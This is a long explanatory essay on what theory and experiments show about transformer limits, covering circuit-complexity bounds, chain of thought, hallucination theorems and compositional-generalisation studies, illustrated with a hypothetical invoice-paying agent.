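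LeCun, one of the doubters, said in 2022 that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Marcus was more accurate in predicting that GPT-5 would disappoint. Many users were disappointed when it launched in August 2025, as the trade magazine R&D World recounts. He took this as a sign that the benefits of scaling were fading, but models have improved a great deal since. His broader claim that scaling wouldn't lead to AGI is true so far, though that would also be the case if scaling were to get there later.

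People who said around the time of GPT-4 that something more was needed were arguably right, since reasoning models and tool use followed. Both came from changes to training and to the software around the model. This gives some support to the view that adding a missing ability doesn't always require a new architecture, although the next missing ability may not arrive in the same way.

Nearly all these predictions concern AGI, a term that the speakers define differently or not at all. Brockman made a prediction closer to trusted automation when he told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that agents that write software would be "incredibly reliable" within a year at most. He did not say what level of reliability he meant, but by the spring of 2027 users should have a fair idea of whether they still need to check the agents' work.

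## What mathematical proofs establish about transformers

Rohan Anil has complained that a transformer has too few layers for hard problems. Theorists have proved related limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, whatever weights training gives it. They have also worked out how much more it can compute when it writes out its reasoning or has more layers. Other theorists have asked why language models state falsehoods, and most of their answers don't depend on the transformer architecture.

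### Circuits of fixed depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared the transformer with a circuit, in which bits flow from the input through simple gates to an output. In a threshold circuit, each gate counts how many of its input bits are 1 and compares the count with a set number. A single gate can take a majority vote among a million bits. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if threshold circuits can solve it with a depth (the longest path from input to output) that stays constant as the input gets longer, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that a huge number of processors working in parallel could solve in a constant number of steps.

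A single forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and then joins the circuits together. Attention needs threshold gates because it averages over many positions in the text. The number of layers doesn't change with the input, so the depth of the combined circuit doesn't either, as TC⁰ requires.

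The 2022 proof assumes that each number inside the network has a limited number of bits, which grows with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to store a position in the text, which takes about 20 bits for a million tokens. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything a computer can had assumed unlimited precision, which no hardware offers. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the limit on what transformers can compute to much higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the 2022 proof's assumption.

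Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the fact that transformers process all positions at once, which also makes them efficient to train. They speculate that any architecture equally suited to parallel training would have similar limits. If so, a rival design could avoid these limits only by giving up some of the parallelism that made large-scale training possible. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that the restriction might help by ruling out complicated solutions that a network would learn badly, though they have no evidence for this.

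Proving that any particular useful problem lies outside TC⁰ is much harder. The usual examples rest on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, whose circuits use gates with at most two inputs and may grow in depth with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. So the claim that a transformer can't keep track of a changing situation depends on both the theorem that one forward pass stays within TC⁰ and the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

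### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time. Here are four swaps:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

To answer in a single forward pass, the model has to read the list of swaps and give the final order without writing out intermediate steps. If it handled one swap per layer, it could not process a list with more swaps than it has layers. It can handle longer lists by combining swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together fill places 1 to 5 with whatever stood in places 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5. The last two fill them from places 5, 2, 4, 3 and 1. The model can compute both rearrangements at the same time, since neither depends on the other, and then apply the first and then the second to get E C D A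 B. Each round of pairing halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20.

The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed. For four cups or fewer, mathematicians know methods that need only a fixed number of rounds, but nobody knows one for five. Tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such method exists, and every transformer that answers immediately must go wrong on some sufficiently long list of swaps.

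However, a list can be very long before the impossibility result applies. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that $4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers are enough for a list of length $n$. By this formula, 45 layers are enough for 1,000 swaps, and 61 layers, the number in the largest K2-Horizon model, would be enough for about 16,000. The impossibility result has no direct consequence for a company whose agent never has to follow a chain that long.

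These figures show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences built from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. In models with 6 to 24 layers, doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their theoretical construction. A 24-layer model reaches a little over 300 steps on their fitted line. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven steps. Training therefore found a fairly efficient method, at least in the best of several runs. But the theorems deal with exact computation, which 95% accuracy is far from, and the remaining errors would matter to a buyer of trusted automation.

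Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a transformer of fixed depth remains in TC⁰ even if its width grows as a fixed power of the input length. This is relevant to the claim that scale alone is enough, because adding parameters without adding depth can help a model store more facts but doesn't remove this limit.

### Writing the steps down

Tracking the cups becomes easy if the model is allowed to write down each order before working out the next. On each pass, it finds the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list, then applies the swap to that order. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, however long the list is. A list of 1,000 swaps takes about 1,000 passes through the same network.

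The 2022 paper notes that its proof doesn't apply here, because the model reads its own output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that such a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine stores its data on a tape. The transformer has no tape, but each token records what the machine wrote and how it moved. To read a cell of the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the machine's last visit to that cell and retrieve the symbol it wrote there.

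How much this helps depends on how the length of the chain grows with the length of the input:

| Extra computation | Amount for an input of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Chain of thought, logarithmic | 10 tokens | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Chain of thought, linear | 1,000 tokens | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can track, including the cups |
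| Chain of thought, polynomial | 1,000,000 tokens, if quadratic | Exactly the problems in P |
| Repeated layers, logarithmic | 10 repeats | Fixed-state tracking, and whether a path connects two points in a network |

The 2023 paper left open whether a chain of thought of logarithmic length might help a little. The 2025 paper proves that a chain this short doesn't take the model outside TC⁰. So if a product limits a model to a very short chain of thought, the chain may help little on problems that need many sequential steps.

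The last row of the table covers looped transformers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for tracking tasks, the model runs a block of eight layers once per round of pairing, then nine more layers. Tracking 1,000 swaps therefore takes 89 layers of computation in a single pass, compared with about 1,000 passes when the model writes out each step. This gives some support to Anil's view that chain of thought is an inefficient way to add depth. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for networks needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or a million for a network of 100 points. Theorists also expect that some problems in P, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, are beyond a logarithmic number of repeats.

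These proofs used a simplified form of attention that gives equal weight to the highest-scoring positions and none to the others. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a 2026 paper closed part of the gap between this simplification and ordinary transformers by showing that transformers with softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine, if their chains of thought have no length limit. This further weakens the argument that the architecture prevents a transformer that writes out its reasoning from doing some computable tasks.

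But a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show how to find them through training. The construction also assumes that every token is correct. If a trained model gets the order of the cups wrong once, it will start from that mistake on the next pass, and all the later orders are likely to be wrong too. Experiments are needed to find out whether models learn to apply such a procedure correctly to longer and less familiar problems.

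### Hallucination Stations

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a much more pessimistic conclusion about agents. They start from the number of operations in a forward pass, which they put at roughly $N^2 \cdot d$ for $N$ input tokens and embeddings of length $d$. On their computer, a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an algebra puzzle.

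They argue that a language model can't correctly do a task that requires more operations than that. Their theorem states that if a prompt contains a task whose number of operations grows at least as fast as $n^3$, where $n$ is smaller than the prompt length, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also argue that if one agent solves such a task, a second agent with the same limit can't in general verify the answer, because verification often takes at least as many operations as the task itself.

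The premise is sound for a single forward pass, but several of the examples don't support the theorem. One is multiplying two matrices, grids of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, which takes about $n^3$ steps by the ordinary method. If the prompt contains both matrices, it has at least $2n^2$ tokens, so a single pass performs at least $4n^4 \cdot d$ operations, more than the task requires. Another example is counting the strings of length $k$ that can be made from $n$ tokens. Sikka and Sikka treat this as if it were as hard as listing them all, but the answer is $n^k$, which can be calculated without listing any. For two tokens and length 20, it is 1,048,576.

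Counting operations can also make a task look easier than it is. Following 1,000 swaps of five cups takes about 1,000 small steps, far fewer than the network performs in one pass. The task is still difficult because the obvious method does the steps in sequence, while the network does most of its arithmetic in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis of depth accounts for this difference.

A more basic objection is that a model doesn't have to finish the task in one pass. Each extra token gives it another pass, and the 2023 result shows that a polynomial number of tokens is enough for every problem in P, including those that take $n^3$ steps. Sikka and Sikka consider this objection but intuitively doubt it. One of their two reasons is that each reasoning step still has the old limit and might itself be too complex. This doesn't hold as a general argument, because any computation can be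 broken into small steps, as the simulation of a Turing machine shows.

Their second reason is that the token budget is often far too small, and this one holds up better. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved a theorem that supports it. Take any budget of reasoning steps, $r(n)$, that is at least as large as the input and grows in a reasonably regular way. For any $\varepsilon>0$, a slightly larger budget solves strictly more problems:

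$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

A model allowed $n^{1.01}$ steps can solve some problems that a model allowed only $n$ steps can't. More generally, however large a model's fixed budget is, a model with a bigger one can solve some problems that it can't. Unlike the claims about TC⁰ and NC¹, this result doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture. Ordinary computers with a fixed running time have the same limit, so it isn't specific to transformers. The proof also doesn't show that the problems beyond a given budget include any that a company cares about.

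Tools weaken the pessimistic conclusion further. A model can write a short program to multiply the matrices, and the harness can run it on an ordinary processor. The model has to recognise the kind of problem, write correct code and pass it the right numbers, none of which gets much harder as the matrices grow. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model. Nearly all the agents that companies deploy are composite systems, so the theorem would have little bearing on them even if its flaws were repaired.

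Sikka and Sikka illustrate the difficulty of checking an answer with a salesperson who wants the shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing a proposed route with every alternative would mean examining about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes. But they rule out shortcuts, so this figure applies only to the crudest method. A standard algorithm that stores the best partial routes needs about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. With enough cities, every known exact method becomes impractical in the worst case, for people and conventional software as well as for language models.

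Many checks also take much less computation than the work they check. A program can confirm that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up 20 distances. It can test a claimed product $C = AB$ of $n \times n$ matrices by picking a random vector $x$ of zeros and ones and comparing $Cx$ with $A(Bx)$. This takes about $n^2$ steps rather than $n^3$ and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so after 20 independent tries the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. This contradicts the claim that verifying an $n^3$ task needs $n^3$ steps.

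Formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, takes this idea further. A model may need a long search to find the proof, but a small, trustworthy program can check each line, so the model doesn't have to be reliable. However, Sikka and Sikka point out that exhaustive checking of large hardware and software designs can become unmanageable, because the number of possible states multiplies with every component. Someone also has to write the specification. For an invoice agent, engineers could use this method to prove that the payment software never pays the same invoice number twice, but not that a supplier exists or that the goods arrived.

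Sikka and Sikka make a good case against asking a language model to do a large calculation without tools, or asking a second model to approve the result by reading it. They don't prove that agents can't be trusted with complex work. Their argument is about what a model has the capacity to compute. Even when a system has enough capacity, the model must still have learned to recognize when its own reasoning isn't enough and it should use a tool.

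### Errors that come from the statistics of training

An agent can also make mistakes unrelated to difficult computation, such as giving the wrong date for a contract because it never learned the right one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors without assuming anything about transformers or next-word prediction. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

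They divide all plausible outputs into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$, and assume that the training text contains only valid outputs. They then imagine a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half its items come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz if it accepts an item as valid whenever it gives that item a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of generating errors, $\mathrm{err}$, then has a minimum that depends on its failure rate in the quiz, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$:

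$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the training text contains items above the threshold and how often the model produces them.

The proof has two cases, because a model can fail the quiz by accepting errors or by rejecting valid items. The model accepts an error when it gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so a model that accepts a tenth of all errors generates errors more than a tenth of the time. If the model rejects valid items, some of the training text falls below this threshold. A calibrated model generates text below the threshold about as often as such text occurs in training. The valid outputs below the threshold have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, because each has a probability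 of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest of the text below the threshold must be errors. The factor of two appears because errors and valid items each make up half the quiz.

A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. A perfectly calibrated model that fails 10% of the quiz will give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate for such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound also subtracts $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples, which is 12 percentage points for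 a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million, so the bound is informative only for large training sets.

This result concerns what a model can learn from limited data, unlike the TC⁰ result, which is about what it can represent. A new architecture trained in the same way on the same text would face the same minimum error rate on arbitrary facts. Architecture does matter for another kind of error, which arises when no setting of the weights could represent the right rule. Kalai and colleagues give the example of old models that predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model lacks the context to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it is wrong at least half the time on a matched pair of sentences. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling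 the word out.

Kalai and colleagues say that the inequality makes hallucination unavoidable only for base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not trained further. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. This is consistent with the inequality because the program is badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$, as it says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, and GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Later training doesn't have to push $\delta$ towards zero, and Kalai and colleagues note that it can move a model away from calibration.

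"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing after post-training because developers use tests that reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With $t=0.9$ the deduction is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose one point by answering and should abstain.

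An invoice agent can abstain by holding a payment for a clerk to review. If Kalai and colleagues are right, developers could make such an agent more trustworthy by changing what training and tests reward, while keeping the same architecture. But how much abstaining helps depends on how well the model estimates its own uncertainty, and their theorem doesn't show that a model can learn to do this well on unfamiliar invoices.

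Their definition of an error also treats harmless and ruinous errors alike, and it leaves out cases where the right answer depends on something missing from the prompt. An earlier version of the theory was even narrower. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it counted only what the source documents contained as fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it stated something true that wasn't in Wikipedia.

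### Inevitable errors and rare ones

Other proofs do conclude that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. They typically use a diagonal argument, which lists all possible models and constructs a set of questions so that each model gets at least one wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that this has limited practical meaning, because a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never fail in use if people rarely ask those questions.

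*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that may keep making errors forever, but only at a limited rate. The algorithm sees examples from an unknown set of valid strings and must produce new ones. The main theorem is that each increase in the permitted error rate lets algorithms succeed on more collections of such sets. For some collections, though, an adversary can present the examples to any algorithm so that it never produces a valid string. Like the inequality of Kalai and colleagues, these results apply to any architecture.

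Worst cases matter as well as the average error rate, even in ordinary office work where most invoices resemble earlier ones, because payments attract people who look for exceptions. If a dishonest supplier finds one unusual invoice format that the agent always approves, he can send it every week, and an error that was negligible across all possible invoices will cause a regular loss.

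## Experiments on transformers trained from scratch

A transformer may be able to represent a procedure and still learn something else in training, such as a shortcut that works on the training examples. To tell the two apart, researchers need problems that are new to the model. They can rarely be sure that a problem is new to a commercial model, because even one that looks original may have been in the model's unpublished training data. So some researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial data, such as strings of letters, invented facts or simulated planets. They generate every example themselves, so they can leave out a combination and know that the model never saw it.

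Most of these experiments test compositional generalisation, which means correctly combining known parts in ways absent from training. For example, a clerk who can convert euros to dollars and apply a discount can handle an invoice that needs both, even if she has never had to do both at once.

### Long multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case that transformers lack this ability. They mostly used GPT-3, which OpenAI had already pretrained, so they controlled only part of its training data. Their three tasks were multiplication, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two that are next to each other in the list. Without extra training, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time.

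The team then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with sizes up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two. The model became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. The result was similar on the list task, where the team trained the model on lists of up to five numbers and tested it on lists of six to ten. Training the model to write out every step didn't help with larger problems, and neither did a $50,000 run that went through the multiplication data 60 times.

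Dziri and colleagues attribute these results to shortcut learning. The last digit of 47 × 83 must be 1, because 7 × 3 is 21, and a model can pick up this pattern without learning to multiply. The models learned such patterns for the first and last digits. They were also more likely to solve a problem if the chains of sub-calculations it required had appeared in training. When GPT-3 got a four-digit by two-digit product right without specific training on that size, its written working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time. The team suspects that many of these products appeared in the pretraining data, which they could have checked if they had trained the model from scratch.

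They also offer a mathematical argument similar to LeCun's complaint that errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and later mistakes hardly ever cancel earlier ones, the chance of getting $n$ steps right is about $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is 37%. The argument applies to anything that carries out steps imperfectly, not only transformers. It also assumes that the system doesn't go back and correct its mistakes, and the team recommends such correction as a remedy.

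In a side experiment, the team trained GPT2-XL from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit, to test whether the tokenizer was causing the errors. The model still failed on three-digit problems. Its training data covered problems of that size, so the failure reflects difficulty in learning multiplication at all and is little evidence about generalisation.

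### Rotating and shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of the GPT and LLaMA designs, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and controlled all the training data. Their main task uses two operations on short strings of letters. Rotating moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question gives a string, usually of four letters, and two operations to apply. The model writes the intermediate string before its answer.

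The models got 100% of the answers and working right on pairs of operations that had appeared in training. Models trained on three of the four possible pairs scored 0.01% on the fourth. They tended to do the first operation correctly and then continue with a familiar pair. For example, one model had only practised rotating (replacing each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet) and then shifting (moving the first letter to the end). Asked to rotate HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC, but then shifted instead of rotating and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

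The opposite error is harder to notice. When the team asked models trained on rotate-then-shift to shift first and then rotate, the models got every answer right but showed the wrong working each time. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models could follow the old procedure and still produce the correct string. Anyone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the models had generalised.

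The models also failed to generalize to other lengths. After training on four-letter strings, they scored 0% on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters and produced four-letter outputs.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from training, and that its success depends on how far a test differs from the training data rather than on architecture or scale. They support this with a theorem, which states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average test error satisfies

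$$R_{\mathrm{test}} \;\leq\; \hat{R}_{\mathrm{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the average training error, $B$ is the largest possible error on one example, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\Delta$ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof has a gap. It treats a model's error on its training examples as an unbiased estimate of its error on other examples from the same distribution, which doesn't hold for a model trained on those very examples. A model that memorised them all could have a training error of zero and still fail on new examples, even with $\Delta=0$. The formula would also add little to the experiments if it held. If the test contains only combinations absent from training, $\Delta$ is 1, and the formula limits the error to something over $2B$,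 when by definition it can't exceed $B$. An upper limit on error also can't show that a model has to fail.

In one experiment on repairing the failure, models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. Developers can therefore fix a gap easily once they know about it, as the K2-Horizon team did with unfamiliar tool formats. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch rather than a cure, because someone has to find each gap first. A company that has stopped checking its invoices would probably discover a gap only after losing money.

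### Orbits without gravity

A model can also make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. Kepler worked out the shape and timing of planetary orbits. Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law covers moons, comets and falling apples. *From Kepler to Newton* and an earlier paper examine whether a transformer trained on planetary motion learns Kepler's kind of knowledge or Newton's.

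The earlier paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), describes a model that was trained on orbits and predicts trajectories very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's law should tend towards the forces the law implies, but this one didn't. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the model's force predictions and got a law that made no physical sense.

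*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred in a transformer of about GPT-2's size even with 20 billion training tokens, and that its cause was still unclear. One possible cause is the training objective. A model that only has to predict the next position can do well with something like Kepler's description, so training does little to make it learn the force. This fits LeCun's view that predicting raw data is a poor way to learn cause and effect. If so, the problem is with the objective and not necessarily with attention.

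The failure to learn the law matters in practice, because models that did better on this kind of test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the same rules. An invoice agent might similarly learn to predict which payments clerks usually approve without learning why, and it would look reliable until the company changed its suppliers.

### When was Barack's wife born?

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, removed a failure of composition by changing only the training data. They illustrate their task with two facts, that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The model has to combine them to say when Barack's wife was born, in a single forward pass and without writing "Michelle" first.

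The main experiment uses an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2 and an invented world of 200 entities and 20 relations, which gives 4,000 single facts. The training data includes all these facts, plus two-step questions made only from 95% of them. Suppose that both facts about Barack and Michelle are in the other 5%. The model learns each fact, and it learns to chain facts from many other examples. It can answer new two-step questions made from the 95%, but its accuracy on questions like the one about Barack's wife stays near zero.

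The explanation draws on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who traced how such a model chains facts. The model's lower layers turn "Barack, wife" into Michelle, and its upper layers then turn "Michelle, born" into 1964. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a fact that the lower layers can retrieve isn't automatically available to the upper ones. The model was trained on "Michelle, born" only as a separate question, never as the second half of a longer one.

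Venuto and Venuto therefore showed the model every single fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front:

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | Barack | wife | – | Michelle |
| Second fact | Michelle | born | – | 1964 |
| Second fact, new format | placeholder | Michelle | born | 1964 |
| Test question, absent from training | Barack | wife | born | 1964 |

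The new format puts "born" in the same position as in the test question and Michelle just before it, where the model would have to infer who she is in the test question. It adds no new facts or two-step questions. Late in training, accuracy on the held-out questions rose to 100%.

The researchers then removed parts of the new training data to see which ones mattered. When only the held-out 5% of facts appeared in the new format, the model still failed on two-step questions about them. Apparently the other 95% also had to appear in that format for the model to connect it with the chaining it had already learned. When only some of the held-out facts appeared in the new format, the model improved only partially. Without any two-step questions in training, the model couldn't answer any kind of two-step question.

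This is good evidence that the gap isn't a fixed limit of the architecture, though the method relied on the researchers already knowing roughly which layers did what and repeating every fact in the right position. On a larger world, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the model improved more slowly and didn't reach full accuracy before training ended. The researchers expect it would have eventually, but they didn't have the computing power to find out. Three-step questions, which they didn't try, might need another copy of each fact.

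An agent that can write out its reasoning can avoid the problem more easily. Once it has written "Michelle", it can look up her year of birth as a single fact.

### How new is a new combination?

Researchers often call a combination of operations unseen if that exact sequence was missing from the training data. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that this label can be misleading. Suppose a model was trained on sorting the letters of a string and then taking the most frequent one. Taking the most frequent letter and then sorting is a different sequence, but it always gives the same answer, because sorting a single letter does nothing. Pruthi and colleagues call such sequences composition equivalent. In their view, a combination is truly new only if it maps inputs to outputs in a way that no training combination did.

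The researchers trained three-layer transformers on sequences of up to six operations and held out a fifth of the sequences for testing. In one version, the operations were six random tables for replacing letters, and no two sequences were equivalent. Models trained to give only the final answer scored 0% on unseen sequences of every length. When the researchers padded the sequences with an operation that does nothing, the same kind of model became nearly perfect. This was because most held-out sequences now matched a training sequence except for the positions of the added operations, not because the model had got better at composing operations.

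The team then used six ordinary string operations, such as sorting letters and extracting vowels, and varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy on unseen sequences |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

These figures count two sequences as equivalent if they give the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, a deliberately low threshold. With a 95% threshold, models scored 84% on a test that supposedly shared nothing with the training data, because the test still included sequences partly equivalent to ones in the training data. A benchmark using the 95% threshold would have credited the models with generalising when they were mostly reusing what they had learned.

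Models that also learned from the intermediate results did much better, and were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the lengths they were trained on, even with the random tables. Zhao and colleagues' models also wrote out their steps, yet scored 0.01%. Variety in training may explain the difference. Pruthi and colleagues' models were trained on 80% of the 720 possible orders of six operations, while Zhao and colleagues' were trained on three pairs made from two operations. With only three pairs, a model can fit the data just as well by memorising each pair as a whole.

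Even the models trained on intermediate results depended on what Pruthi and colleagues call module coverage, meaning whether each operation had appeared in similar positions and next to similar neighbours. For sequences of $k$ operations, they measure the change in positions as

$$D_{\mathrm{pos}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

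where $T_j$ is the operation in position $j$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if every operation is as common in each position during testing as it was in training. Accuracy fell steadily as this number rose. The models also did worse on sequences much shorter or longer than those they had practised.

Equivalent sequences also made the written steps less trustworthy. With the ordinary string operations, models sometimes reached the right final answer through wrong intermediate results. With the random tables, which allowed no such shortcuts, step and answer scores were identical.

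A company testing an invoice agent faces the same difficulty. A batch of "new" invoices may require only familiar checks in a different order that doesn't affect the result. High accuracy on that batch is weak evidence that the agent can handle an invoice that requires it to combine two known rules into a decision it has never had to make.

### From small models to large ones

Large pretrained models learn from a far wider range of material than these small ones, so they may learn more general procedures. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter puzzles. Both scored 100% on the pairs of operations used in fine-tuning. On a new pair, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%.

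But after fine-tuning on two-step problems, both models also scored 0% on one-step problems. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about three million examples, and may have taught the models to always do two steps. The result is a reason for a company to be careful about fine-tuning a model heavily on its own narrow set of invoices, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model fails to learn from broad pretraining.

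Pruthi and colleagues tried a more realistic task, in which Llama 3-8B had to predict the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning helped a lot when it included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, and only a little otherwise. This remained true when they replaced function names with random strings, so the model wasn't just matching names to answers. They don't claim that equivalent programs explain the whole improvement, since they couldn't control real programs as tightly as strings of letters.

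The two-step problem seems to occur in large models even without special fine-tuning. Venuto and Venuto cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues, who took pretrained models that had failed such questions and copied each model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one. This recovered the right answer in up to 66% of cases. The models had apparently worked out the equivalent of "Michelle" too late to look up her year of birth in the remaining layers.

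The mechanisms found in small models seem to carry over to large models better than the scores do. A score of 0% usually occurs because the researchers left every example of some kind out of the training data. A large model's training data will have fewer such gaps, but the model's users don't know where they are.

### Would another kind of network do better?

Zhao and colleagues found that architecture made little difference when they compared GPT and LLaMA models. Both are transformers, so the comparison can't show how a different kind of network would have done.

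An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, varied the depth of a transformer. They used a version of SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes "jump jump". They trained very small models on short commands and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 action words. Accuracy was between about 40% and 60% whether the model had one layer or ten. It was lower, at 35% to 47%, when each training command contained only one action word, because the model could not learn how "then" joins two actions. Increasing the number of action words in the training commands from two to four improved accuracy only a little.

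Depth mattered much more in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on tracking swaps, a task that requires many steps in sequence. Adding layers may help a model carry out a long procedure without helping it learn the right one from narrow data.

An and Du also added a penalty to the training objective for representing a phrase in a way that a small network can't predict from its parts. Accuracy on longer commands improved by a statistically significant amount. The reason is less clear, because they define the representation of a phrase such as "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". A simple formula can compute that average exactly, however well the model captures the phrase's meaning.

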